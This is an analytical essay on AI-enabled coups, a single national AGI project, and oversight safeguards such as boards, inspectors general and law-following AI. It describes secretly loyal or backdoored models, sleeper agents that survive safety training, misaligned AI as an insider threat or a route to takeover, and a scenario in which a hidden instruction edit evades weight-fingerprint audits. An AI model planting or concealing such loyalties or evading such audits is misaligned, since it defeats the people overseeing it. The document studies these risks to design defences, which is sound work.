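The main reply, drawn from the history of coups, is that a plotter needs most of the military to hesitate rather than join him. An executive coup may also never offer an obvious moment at which to resist. Davidson expects that a president with a loyal robot force would use it sparingly, perhaps to send protesters home, while gradually ignoring more of the limits on his power. Courts can rule against each step, but each ruling he ignores without consequences makes the next one less likely to matter. This reply is convincing for a country that has automated much of its military, but much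 less so for the years before that, when human officers would still control most of the weapons.

### Could the AI betray the plotters?

If developers fail to solve alignment, AI systems might take power from the people who thought they controlled them. Filan suggested that this should frighten potential plotters. An executive who succeeds in giving a model a hidden aim has learned that models can hide their aims, so he should wonder whether this one has another, hidden from him. Even if he were 95 percent sure it did not, he would be taking a 5 percent chance with his own comfortable life and everyone else's future.

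Davidson was only partly persuaded. He replied that a model can pass tests it has been trained to pass much more easily than it can work out alone how to deceive its developers, so secret loyalties will probably become possible before AI can plot successfully for itself. He added that a company might have private tests that it believed no model could cheat. He also expects companies to sell their AI widely despite some risk of misalignment, and adding a loyalty to the chief executive might not make that risk look much larger. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push the AI into the military faster than a cautious company would, and that fear of misalignment might then deter the plotter.

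That fear deters a plotter only if he feels it. A president who wrongly believed that his AI was aligned could still overthrow the government, and Davidson thinks this would prepare the way for the AI to replace him. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore treats misalignment as something that could shorten a dictatorship rather than prevent one. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that agencies should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats, since a model can misuse its authorized access to classified information and secure networks. Their advice would apply to a plotter too. Replacing people with AI leaves fewer who might report him, but it also makes him depend more on a system whose motives he may be unable to check.

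### How likely is it?

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10 percent, gave no date, and called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligence, that either their leaders or the government will have great power over it, and that some of those leaders will use it to increase their influence. He is less sure that anyone would go as far as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work.

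Davidson supposed that two such uncertain steps had a 40 percent chance each. Multiplying them gives 16 percent, which he treated as roughly in the range of 10. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup and their risks might have to be added. Changing either 40 percent guess to 20 would halve the result, changing it to 60 would raise the result by half, and there is no record of similar events to test the guesses against. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the danger about as seriously as a takeover by AI itself, which he also puts at roughly 10 percent.

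His estimate covers the United States in general, and a national project would change some of its assumptions. AI would be certain, not just likely, to be concentrated in one organization, and the president and the company's leaders would be in the same chain of command. The two routes would then no longer be separate, because the two sides could watch each other but could also cooperate.

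## Is one national project more dangerous than several companies?

Keeping the companies separate would preserve some distance between the president and the people who build the AI. But separate companies race each other, and each one gives spies another place to steal model weights. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weigh these effects in Forethought's December 2024 note on a single Western project, updated in March 2025.

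In this comparison, the government either merges the leading developers or shuts down all but one, so that only one organization trains the most capable models. Strict regulation does not count as a merger, because several companies would still own and operate the models they trained, even if officials had to approve every large training run.

### How a merger concentrates power

A merged project would have more computing power and more researchers than any of the companies had before. It would also have no rivals, and rivals are among the few outsiders with the expertise to recognize a rigged model. They also profit from exposing one. Competition gives each company a reason to prove that its AI serves customers rather than the company itself. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a single project could probably hide a secret loyalty more easily. Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 is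 a small example of how another company can raise a problem that the developer considers minor. But a dishonest chief executive could also use fierce competition as an excuse to skip checks on training.

A merger would also reduce the public's access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, while a monopoly can keep its best system to itself. One commenter replied that people could wait a few more years for better AI. The authors answered that they were worried about the imbalance of power during the wait, when only the project would have extraordinary abilities. Another commenter expected a monopoly to sell its AI anyway, because it could charge very high prices. But it could sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own use.

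The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. Every AGI developer will probably work closely with Washington, but the president's attention is limited. With fewer projects, each would get more of it, and more help from the rest of the government. Supporters of a national project want this close supervision, but it carries the risk Kahn described, that supervisors side with a company they rely on.

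In the dispute with the Pentagon, the existence of several companies protected Anthropic's right to refuse, but it also made the refusal matter less, because OpenAI could take Anthropic's place.

Congress could require a merged project to share its models or stay out of politics. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because the government could change them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. They don't know how much more a merger would concentrate power, but think the increase would be smaller if one company was going to pull far ahead anyway. They also mention that a merger could instead spread power if a slow national project let China keep up when separate American companies would have left it behind, but they give this possibility little weight.

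### Racing at home and with China

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them into one project would remove the pressure from American competitors. Davidson and Hadshar accept this benefit but think it may be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other too and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition can also improve safety if companies scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers by being more trustworthy.

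The discussion that followed showed little sign of this. One critic had seen companies share little safety research that was relevant to their products. In 2025 the critic added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. A co-author agreed that this counted against relying on consumers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better.

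A national project's effect on the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can stop to test a dangerous system with less risk of being overtaken, so it is more likely to do so. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing later, if the government used the extra lead to slow down at the critical time. A national project might speed up development by pooling all the companies' computers.

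China would probably respond, though. It might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. An American government that created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to announce a pause, even if it could pause without losing its lead. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger could either increase or reduce racing with China.

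Pooling computers might not make American development faster. In a comment on Forethought's note, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, how to fix a failed training run, or which research to drop, so a badly run organization with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. With several companies, the country benefits from whichever makes these decisions best, but a merged project has only one set of managers. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development, though she said she could change her mind if the project had far more computing power.

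Some commenters thought a slower project would be an advantage because it would leave more time to solve alignment. That works only if China slows down too. Otherwise the delay uses up the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution. One author also objected that bureaucracy makes a project less competent as well as slower, and that the months before superintelligence would require unusually good judgment.

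A more persuasive argument for merging is that one project could be much easier to stop than several at once, as the paper acknowledges. If its researchers found early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could investigate without falling behind another American company, and they would have fewer people to persuade. But the same few people could also decide to ignore the signs, and no other American developer could prove them wrong.

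### Are the weights safer in one place?

One of the main reasons people propose a merger is that the companies' security is weak. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), criticized the labs for comparing their security with that of tech startups instead of national defense projects. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and help from the government's best specialists. Davidson and Hadshar agree that its model weights would probably be harder to steal.

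They doubt that this settles the question, partly because the project might be very large. Suppose three companies have 100 employees each, and the government replaces them with a crash program that employs 1,000. The merged project has one security department instead of three, but more than three times as many people a spy could recruit. China might also try harder to steal the weights, and start sooner, before the defenses were ready.

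One critic questioned this last point, arguing that a model that can do a given amount of damage is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. The fair comparison is therefore between one project and several at the same level of capability, and the option with better security should be safer. The authors replied that if the US government put all its resources into one AGI project, the merger itself would give Chinese leaders more reason to believe that AGI mattered above everything else and that the United States meant to dominate. The critic found this plausible, but noted that a government might merge the companies for safety rather than to beat China. That would alarm Beijing less, but most American advocates have not presented the idea that way.

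Another criticism is that if several companies have equally capable models, a thief needs to rob only one of them, which could be the least secure. One commenter supposed that an attack on a single project had a 50 percent chance of success. Three companies might each attract less effort, lowering the chance to about 33 percent per company, but the chance of at least one successful theft would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. For three companies to be as safe as the single project, the chance of success against each would have to fall to about 21 percent.

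This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If the government made every company use the same well-tested security system, the chances would rise and fall together, and the disadvantage of having three targets would shrink. (A flaw in that system would then expose them all.)

Another defense of having several companies is that they only have to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project. Specialists often use a scale on which Security Level 5 means protection against the most capable and determined governments, the standard that *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* considers necessary. One proponent of this defense expected that the US government could provide Level 4, and perhaps Level 5, to between two and five projects. That is an informed guess by someone who admits to not being a security expert, but there is a partial precedent.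 Since 1952 the United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, which compete and review each other's work. Guarding more than one secret laboratory is therefore feasible, although both are under the Energy Department and so aren't independent of the government.

Davidson and Hadshar think merging the companies into one national project is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing the model weights than to stop China. Terrorists and small states would face better defenses and might not try any harder to overcome them. China has the skill to overcome strong defenses, and a merger might give it more reason to try.

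### A tentative guess against merging

Davidson and Hadshar's main conclusion is that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would probably be bad overall because of the risk from concentrated power. They are more confident that readers shouldn't feel very sure a merger would be good.

The guess rests on three judgments. They had seen no design for a single project with safeguards that looked nearly strong enough. They also expected a merger to do little to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, since China would probably speed up in response and regulation could control most of the racing at home without one. And they thought the government would be able and willing to secure several companies. They say they could be wrong about each of these.

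They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people who study the subject would estimate. They did not build a model to compare that risk with the risk of dictatorship. A simple calculation shows how much that comparison matters. Suppose a merger would raise the chance of a dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and that a dictatorship would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The table gives the change in the combined risk, using invented figures. A plus sign means that merging raises the risk.

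| Chance of AI catastrophe without a merger | Merger cuts it by a fifth | Merger doesn't affect it | Merger raises it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +1.4 points | +3 points | +3.8 points |
| 50% | −7 points | +3 points | +8 points |

A reader who expects a merger to cut the danger from misaligned AI by a fifth should favor it if they put that danger above 15 percent. Such a reader can accept everything Davidson and Hadshar say about power and still reach the opposite conclusion. But if a merger would intensify the race with China and make AI less safe, a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case against merging.

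The answer also depends on how bad a human dictatorship would be. If it were half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the 3 extra points would count as 1.5, and the merger would come out very slightly ahead even with the lower estimate. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a human dictator could plausibly be worse than an AI takeover. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. A commenter on the piece recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that rule by a human was probably better. Readers who agree with the commenter have less reason than Davidson to fear a merger.

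### Do more projects mean more chances of disaster?

Another commenter compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn with some dangerous balls in it. If one misaligned AI could ruin the world, and attack is easier than defense, society should run as few AGI projects as possible. If each project has a 5 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 14 percent for three projects and 26 percent for six.

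These figures assume that each project's result is independent, but the companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. They also assume that each project runs the risk only once, but a merged project would train one generation of models after another. Still, the argument doesn't depend on companies racing each other, because six careful companies would run the risk more often than one.

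One author replied that a good project might make the others safe. It could solve alignment and share the solution, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead AI to seek power, which would change how every developer behaved. This author thought five projects, two of which had solved alignment, would be safer than a single project with a 40 percent chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. The author conceded that a single project might become the safer option once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world, because one bad project could then do damage that a good one could not repair.

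By 2025 the same author had become more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This is sensible if the benefit of extra projects falls quickly. A second project adds a rival that can detect wrongdoing by the first, but a sixth adds little to the other five. Every additional project also has to be guarded and can go wrong.

### Why good intentions might not help

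Supporters of a merger can reply that the outcome depends on who is in charge. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues against relying on this. He compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it. The wisest characters refuse to take it.

The essay attributes the corrupting effect of power to ordinary causes. Most people want to do good but also want other things, and society keeps them decent partly by rewarding kindness and punishing cruelty. Hiding one's motives all the time is hard, so people often find it easier to become more decent than to pretend. Someone with enough power no longer needs other people's approval. Subordinates stop offering criticism, which distorts the leader's view of the world, and anyone who did something slightly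 wrong to gain power has a reason to keep justifying it. A powerful organization also attracts people who want power.

A leader's past behavior is a weak guide to how they would act once in control of AGI, because it comes from a time when other people could still punish misconduct. This is as true of a well-meaning scientist as of a president. A leader would also have a respectable reason to keep power, because doing so leaves every option open, including sharing it later.

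Cotton-Barratt also objects that even if the leaders stayed kind, everyone else would live at their mercy, which he compares to having a benevolent slave master. A project that suddenly gained the power to take over the world would be illegitimate in this sense even if most people later liked the results. He thinks an international coalition would be better but would still need citizens' consent, which is hard to obtain if AI is advancing very quickly.

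He suggests that three projects, or "rings", would be much less worrying than one. They would have to compete for customers, and those customers, using strong AI of their own, could demand evidence that no model was secretly loyal to its developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But the three could also collude, and he says they would still hold a lot of concentrated power.

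The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be unavoidable, or even the best option, for example because it makes high safety standards easier to coordinate. He wants the people who choose it to recognize its problems, because he would then trust their decision more. That is reasonable, but leaders who feel uneasy about having too much power can still keep it.

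### A private leader could also decide for everyone

Leaving AGI to companies does not guarantee that several of them will share power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a large intelligence explosion turned the first successful project into something like a world government. Someone in that project would have to decide what its AI obeys, and the most obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board. If the AI then became superintelligent long before anyone else's, the project could build an army, disarm other countries and stop rivals from catching up. Others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

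In a private company, the AI might be loyal to the chief executive from the beginning. If it was formally loyal to the company, the chief executive could still outwit the board, make a deal with the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the AI was powerful enough. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would have the final say over how everyone else lived. Corporate law was never meant to control that kind of power. Democratic governments at least have experience controlling political power, and a better claim to use it.

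But Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far. The company's government already has an army, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force or threaten to. No domestic authority could do the same to a government's own project. Foreign countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received the model weights, though this is harder if the most important of those countries already belong to the project.

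Protection from a private ruler may depend on the government's ability to take control, and doing so could create a national project in a hurry. Forethought considers this a reason to plan a government-led project earlier and to involve several democracies. It argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people would multiply the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world would multiply it by only about ten. By that reasoning, avoiding rule by one person is much more important than including every country.

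This need not contradict Davidson and Hadshar's preference for several projects, because the two notes rest on different assumptions. The later one is about what would be best if the first project is going to dominate everyone, and is explicitly not an all-things-considered judgment. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could keep the leader from getting so far ahead. If they are wrong, the number of companies at the start will matter less, because one of them will end up with nearly all the power.

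### The number of projects and the quality of control

Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by friends of the president, or an accountable organization that shares access to its models. Several companies could work under rules that prevent dangerous training, or under rules that waste their time without preventing it. It makes little sense to compare the best national project with the companies as they are now, or well-regulated companies with the worst national project.

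A good national project and good regulation of several companies also both need a competent government, so if one is possible, the other probably is too. Officials who can't regulate five companies may not be able to control one national project either. One commenter gave up on writing about the benefits of a national project because they expected Trump to put someone careless in charge. Trump would also appoint the companies' regulators, so this argument counts against both arrangements. It counts more against the national project, because a careless director would make all the decisions, including those a regulator would leave to other people.

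Three developers that depend on the same officials for contracts, chips and permission to release their models may be no more willing to defy those officials than a single project would be. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 compete with each other, but they all have to stay on reasonable terms with the same president. They could restrain him only if at least one of them could refuse his demands and stay in business.

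When it is unclear which arrangement is better, Patel's point that nationalization is hard to undo is a reason to keep several projects. A government can still merge separate companies if racing or theft becomes too serious, but the leaders of a merged project might be able to resist a later split. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months, or who thinks the weights are about to be stolen, may reasonably decide there is no time to wait.

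The number of projects may also be harder to influence than the details. As one commenter pointed out, a president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge the companies, then leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

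## What rules could keep a national project answerable?

Officials settling those details could start from Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design, the most detailed set of rules for a national project so far. She takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs, and asks only how to limit the damage if it does. Her main worry is AI that escapes human control, so most of her rules are meant to ensure somebody can stop the project in time.

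### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project. Its members would have votes, unlike the scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945. They would also have the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors who work there.

Each new model would need the board's approval at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone in the project uses the model, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Without one, the model could not proceed to that step. A simple majority could approve small, reversible changes, such as a new testing method. Using a new model inside the project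 would require a supermajority of unspecified size.

The checkpoint before internal use closes a gap that most of the other proposals leave open, and that OpenBrain exploits in "AI 2027".

Any employee could halt a training run by going to the duty officer, a post that senior staff would hold in turn. The officer would stay away from the model so that it couldn't talk him out of acting. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the halt to the internal auditors and a risk team. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training. She compares the employee's power to halt training to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. The president could also order a halt on his own, for example during a diplomatic crisis. His order would go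 through the same duty officer because the data centers would have no outside connection.

For slower disagreements, she borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. A panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection, and the objector can appeal. An objector who wants to stay anonymous could have a surrogate argue the case. Existing law may not protect objectors from retaliation. It covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree whether the danger exists. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

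She also suggests a special inspector general, like the ones who audited the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue of 2008. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers, and their reports go to Congress. A separate team would work only on estimating risks, so that the people who wanted to launch a model would not be the ones assessing it.

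### The danger outside its scope

Hastings-Woodhouse lists an "internal coup" among the crises the project should plan for, alongside war, theft of the weights and a Chinese AGI. If people in the project tried to seize power with its AI, she writes, the response might have to include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. But in a footnote she says the concentration of power is outside the scope of her report, though it deserves serious consideration.

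She confines the board, as far as possible, to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to the rest of the government, partly so that the board doesn't become too powerful. A model that worked perfectly and obeyed one person might therefore pass every checkpoint. The board could also set a limit for the risk of one person controlling the model, but she suggests that the project might tolerate more of this risk than of losing control of the AI. Military intervention would work against a rogue director but hardly against a president, who commands the military.

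### Safeguards against the people in charge

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against a centralized project unless other risks make it necessary. If the government creates one anyway, they want a public-private partnership rather than nationalization, with oversight by congressional committees and courts and a management structure in which no official can decide too much alone.

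The main proposed defense against secret loyalties is an audit of each model for hidden aims. Besides questioning the model, auditors should be able to inspect its internal workings, training data, training code and the record of every change to that code, because planting a loyalty may require unusual steps that show up there. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Immediately after training, someone should calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the weights, and store it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, their fingerprint would no longer match the stored one.

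These audits would be least reliable in a single national project. Its staff would know more than anyone else about how to hide a loyalty. If the auditors used the project's AI, it might share the loyalty they were looking for.

For the armed forces, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no one person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Officers could each control a small group of machines, or a large group could act together only on orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Each machine should have a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. A more speculative rule would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. That rule would restrain a president more than most of the others, because he would again need soldiers willing to fire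 on citizens.

The armed forces should also buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could corrupt enough of the military's AI to matter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that this fails if all the suppliers use AI from the same project to design their products. A single national project therefore comes close to ruling out this safeguard. A second laboratory with its own models would restore some of it, much as the United States has both Livermore and Los Alamos to design nuclear weapons, but the country would then have two projects instead of one.

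The last recommendation is that no capability should belong to one institution alone. If the president and the project's executives can use an AI that is very good at political strategy, then auditors, project employees and legislators from more than one party should have the same version. More dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, would stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them. An institution that can't have access to a capability should at least see the records of how others use it.

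### A project that only trains models

Forethought's note on a single Western project suggests a different way to limit the project's power. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access.

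The companies' engineers would then work with the project's models every day and might notice something odd. They would also do much of the later training that shapes whom a model obeys, so the project's director would no longer make that decision for the whole country. Forethought would also like to restrict the project's legal rights, such as by barring it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying.

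But a loyalty planted early might survive the companies' later training. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide an aim until they can act on it, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden aim. The project would also keep its best model. Once AI does most AI research, even a project that only trains models would run an enormous AI workforce that answered to the director. Forbidding the project to use its own models would prevent this, but a government that believed it was in a race would probably not accept the resulting delay.

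### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who might have refused illegal orders, the AI could refuse them instead. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI doing the government's most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, should refuse to violate a core set of laws, including the Constitution and criminal law. The Institute for Law & AI uses a similar definition of what AI should refuse, which also covers illegal methods of carrying out a lawful order.

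O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call the alternative "AI henchmen", systems trained to be loyal without any legal limit. They use a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. Human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they didn't, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI system. It could also break the law less visibly, for instance by choosing the president's opponents for tax audits without leaving a record of the decision.

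Under one proposal, Congress would fund government AI only if the agency first proved, by a specified test, that the AI followed the law. A rule written for police and prosecutors might not cover an AGI project, because research isn't a coercive power, so Congress would have to name the project in the law. It would also have to ban some things that may not be illegal now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of planting a secret loyalty in an AI.

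The hardest cases are those where the law is unclear. Developers could train an AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. Developers could instead train it to follow a committee's interpretation, but if powerful AI deferred completely, the committee could take power by issuing an absurd ruling. (Courts can't do this today, because nobody would obey.) Or they could let the AI interpret the rules itself, and hope that it didn't act on a loophole. *AI-Enabled Coups* doesn't choose between these options, but recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before relying on them.

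O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise two more problems. A developer could include a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the legal limits. A president could also object that Congress was intruding on his authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think this objection has good answers, but want the constitutional case to be airtight, given the Supreme Court's sympathy for presidential power. The full article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), describes the idea as only a first step.

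### Who can dismiss the overseers?

Boards, inspectors and auditors can restrain a president only if they keep their jobs when they displease him. Hastings-Woodhouse would fill her board much as presidents fill the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which monitors safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. Each has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. According to the DNFSB, its members must also be respected experts in nuclear safety.

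The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board because it can refuse or suspend a power plant's license. But the commission mostly regulates companies. A national AGI project would be closer to the nuclear weapons sites, where the energy secretary is both operator and regulator (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). There, the board only advises the secretary. The Department of Energy has to give the board access and respond to its recommendations but, according to Exchange Monitor, doesn't have to follow them.

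Even this modest overseer has nearly stopped working, without being abolished. In January 2025 it fell to two members, one short of a quorum, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Another member's term ended that October, leaving one, Nuclear News reported in *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). A law Congress passed in December 2019 generally bars members from staying on after their terms. It makes an exception when a departure would cost the board its quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum. Exchange Monitor reported in October 2025 that Trump had nominated nobody since returning to office. The Spokesman-Review explained that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to give only informal advice. In a statement that month, the DNFSB (2025) asked for new nominations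 and for "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites.

The president can also dismiss most overseers he dislikes. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported the independence of many agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of other bodies at will too. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of that institution's distinct history, which an AGI board would lack.

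The ruling makes it hard to give Hastings-Woodhouse's board both power and independence. The Court reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. A board that could block a training run would very likely exercise such power, so the president could fire its members. A board that only gave advice would have a stronger, though still uncertain, claim to protection from firing, but the project could ignore its advice.

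Federal employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of that board.

Congress still has some tools, and the most useful may be deciding what happens when seats on a safety board are empty. The weapons sites kept operating without a functioning board. If the law instead barred an AGI project from passing a checkpoint without the board's vote, empty seats would stop the project, and the president would have a reason to fill them.

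The Congressional Research Service also notes that a supermajority requirement can force the president's party to win over a member of the other party. On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes would do this, but only if the law required four even when seats were vacant. Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. If a president did the same to an AGI board that counted only its remaining members, three loyal members could then approve anything. If approval always took four votes, the board couldn't approve anything after the firings until the Senate confirmed a replacement, though a friendly Senate could confirm a compliant one.

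Congress could also rely on officials whom the president can't fire, such as the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Only Congress can remove this official, so the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress could not give the official executive powers. The GAO can examine a project and report on it, but it can't order the project to stop.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What they can see | If the project ignores them |
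|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (power plants) | President and Senate | Probably the president, at will | Licensed plants and their records | They can suspend a license |
| DNFSB (weapons sites) | President and Senate | Unsettled; he can also leave seats empty | Sites, staff and information | The department must still respond |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | President and Senate | Probably the president, at will | Whatever on-site contractors see | The project breaks the law; a court or Congress must act |
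| Special inspector general | Usually president and Senate | President, after notice to Congress | Agency records | Congress receives a report |
| Head of GAO | President and Senate, from a list that Congress suggests | Congress only | Agency records, with limits on intelligence | Congress receives a report |

The legal requirement to give 30 days' notice before dismissing inspectors general protects them only weakly. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving that notice. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

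### Three possible abusers

These weaknesses matter much less if the abuser is a chief executive or a defense official, since neither can fire the board or appoint its members. The next table rates each safeguard against all three kinds of abuser, assuming the people who run the safeguard are honest.

| Safeguard | Chief executive | Defense official | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board votes at checkpoints | Strong | Strong on training, weak on use | Weak: he can fire members |
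| Staff halts and dissent panels | Useful until AI replaces the staff | Useful, if the panel is outside his command | Weak: he can overrule officials who support the staff |
| Special inspector general | Strong | Strong | Can warn Congress before losing the job |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Strong, if the auditors are outsiders | Useful | Useful only if the results leave the executive branch |
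| Limits on one person's command | Little effect: he commands no troops | Strong | Useful, if the law sets them |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Strong, but hard to keep in a single project | Some help | Weak: he can give them all the same order |
| Access for several institutions | Strong | Useful | Useful, if Congress gets the same models |
| Training-only project | Reduces his reach | Little effect | Little effect |
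| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Strong against clear crimes | Strong against clear crimes | Potentially strong, if outsiders can check the training |

The rules in the two rows about AI and access depend least on anyone's job security, because a president can't intimidate a model or quickly take away one that Congress already has. But both rules depend on knowing which model is running and what instructions it has.

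### A secret change to the model's instructions

Suppose the project's AI follows published rules that put the law above anyone's orders. The president tells the project's director to add a secret rule requiring the AI to accept any White House certification that an order is legal, and to tell nobody. The president classifies the instruction, and only five people know about it.

The director can make the change in minutes by editing the standing instructions that the model reads whenever it runs, which leaves the weights untouched. Retraining the model is more thorough, but it takes longer and changes the weights.

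A fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal retraining but not an edit to its instructions. To catch both, auditors would also need a fingerprint of the instructions and a reliable way to check which instructions each running copy was using. Inspecting a clean copy in a government test center would not show whether the copy in the White House had been changed. Records of the model's answers might expose the change if they went automatically to someone outside the executive branch.

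Hastings-Woodhouse's board would probably not notice new instructions for a model already in use, because none of her four checkpoints covers them. If a member found out, the president could say that whose legal advice the AI accepts has nothing to do with technical safety. A junior engineer could halt the retraining for a few hours, but that power wouldn't cover an edit to a text file. The president's power to pause the project wouldn't help, since he is the one abusing the project.

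One of the five might report the order, but anonymity would offer little protection in a group that small, and a complaint to the project's leaders would reach the people who had given the order. It would be better to go to an inspector general, as an intelligence employee did in August 2019 with a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence didn't pass it to Congress within the seven days the law allowed. The inspector general then told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, and Congress received it about two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The process exposed the problem, but it took more than six weeks and relied on an official who was willing to risk his job.

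The AI might object as well. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that research AI refuse to help plant secret loyalties, and that AI alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Both rules would work if the director asked the AI to change its written instructions, but an engineer could edit them by hand. If the AI had been trained to respect the law strongly enough to override those instructions, it might still disobey the new rule. That would protect well against the edit, so a careful plotter would retrain the model.

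A law-abiding AI might also conclude that the rule was lawful. Executive branch officials normally follow the Justice Department's legal opinions, so an AI that accepted the White House's view could claim to be doing the same. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposed funding condition would help. If Congress required the project's AI to put the law first and banned secret changes, the order would be plainly illegal. The engineers would have a clear reason to refuse it, and a court would have one to block it once somebody sued.

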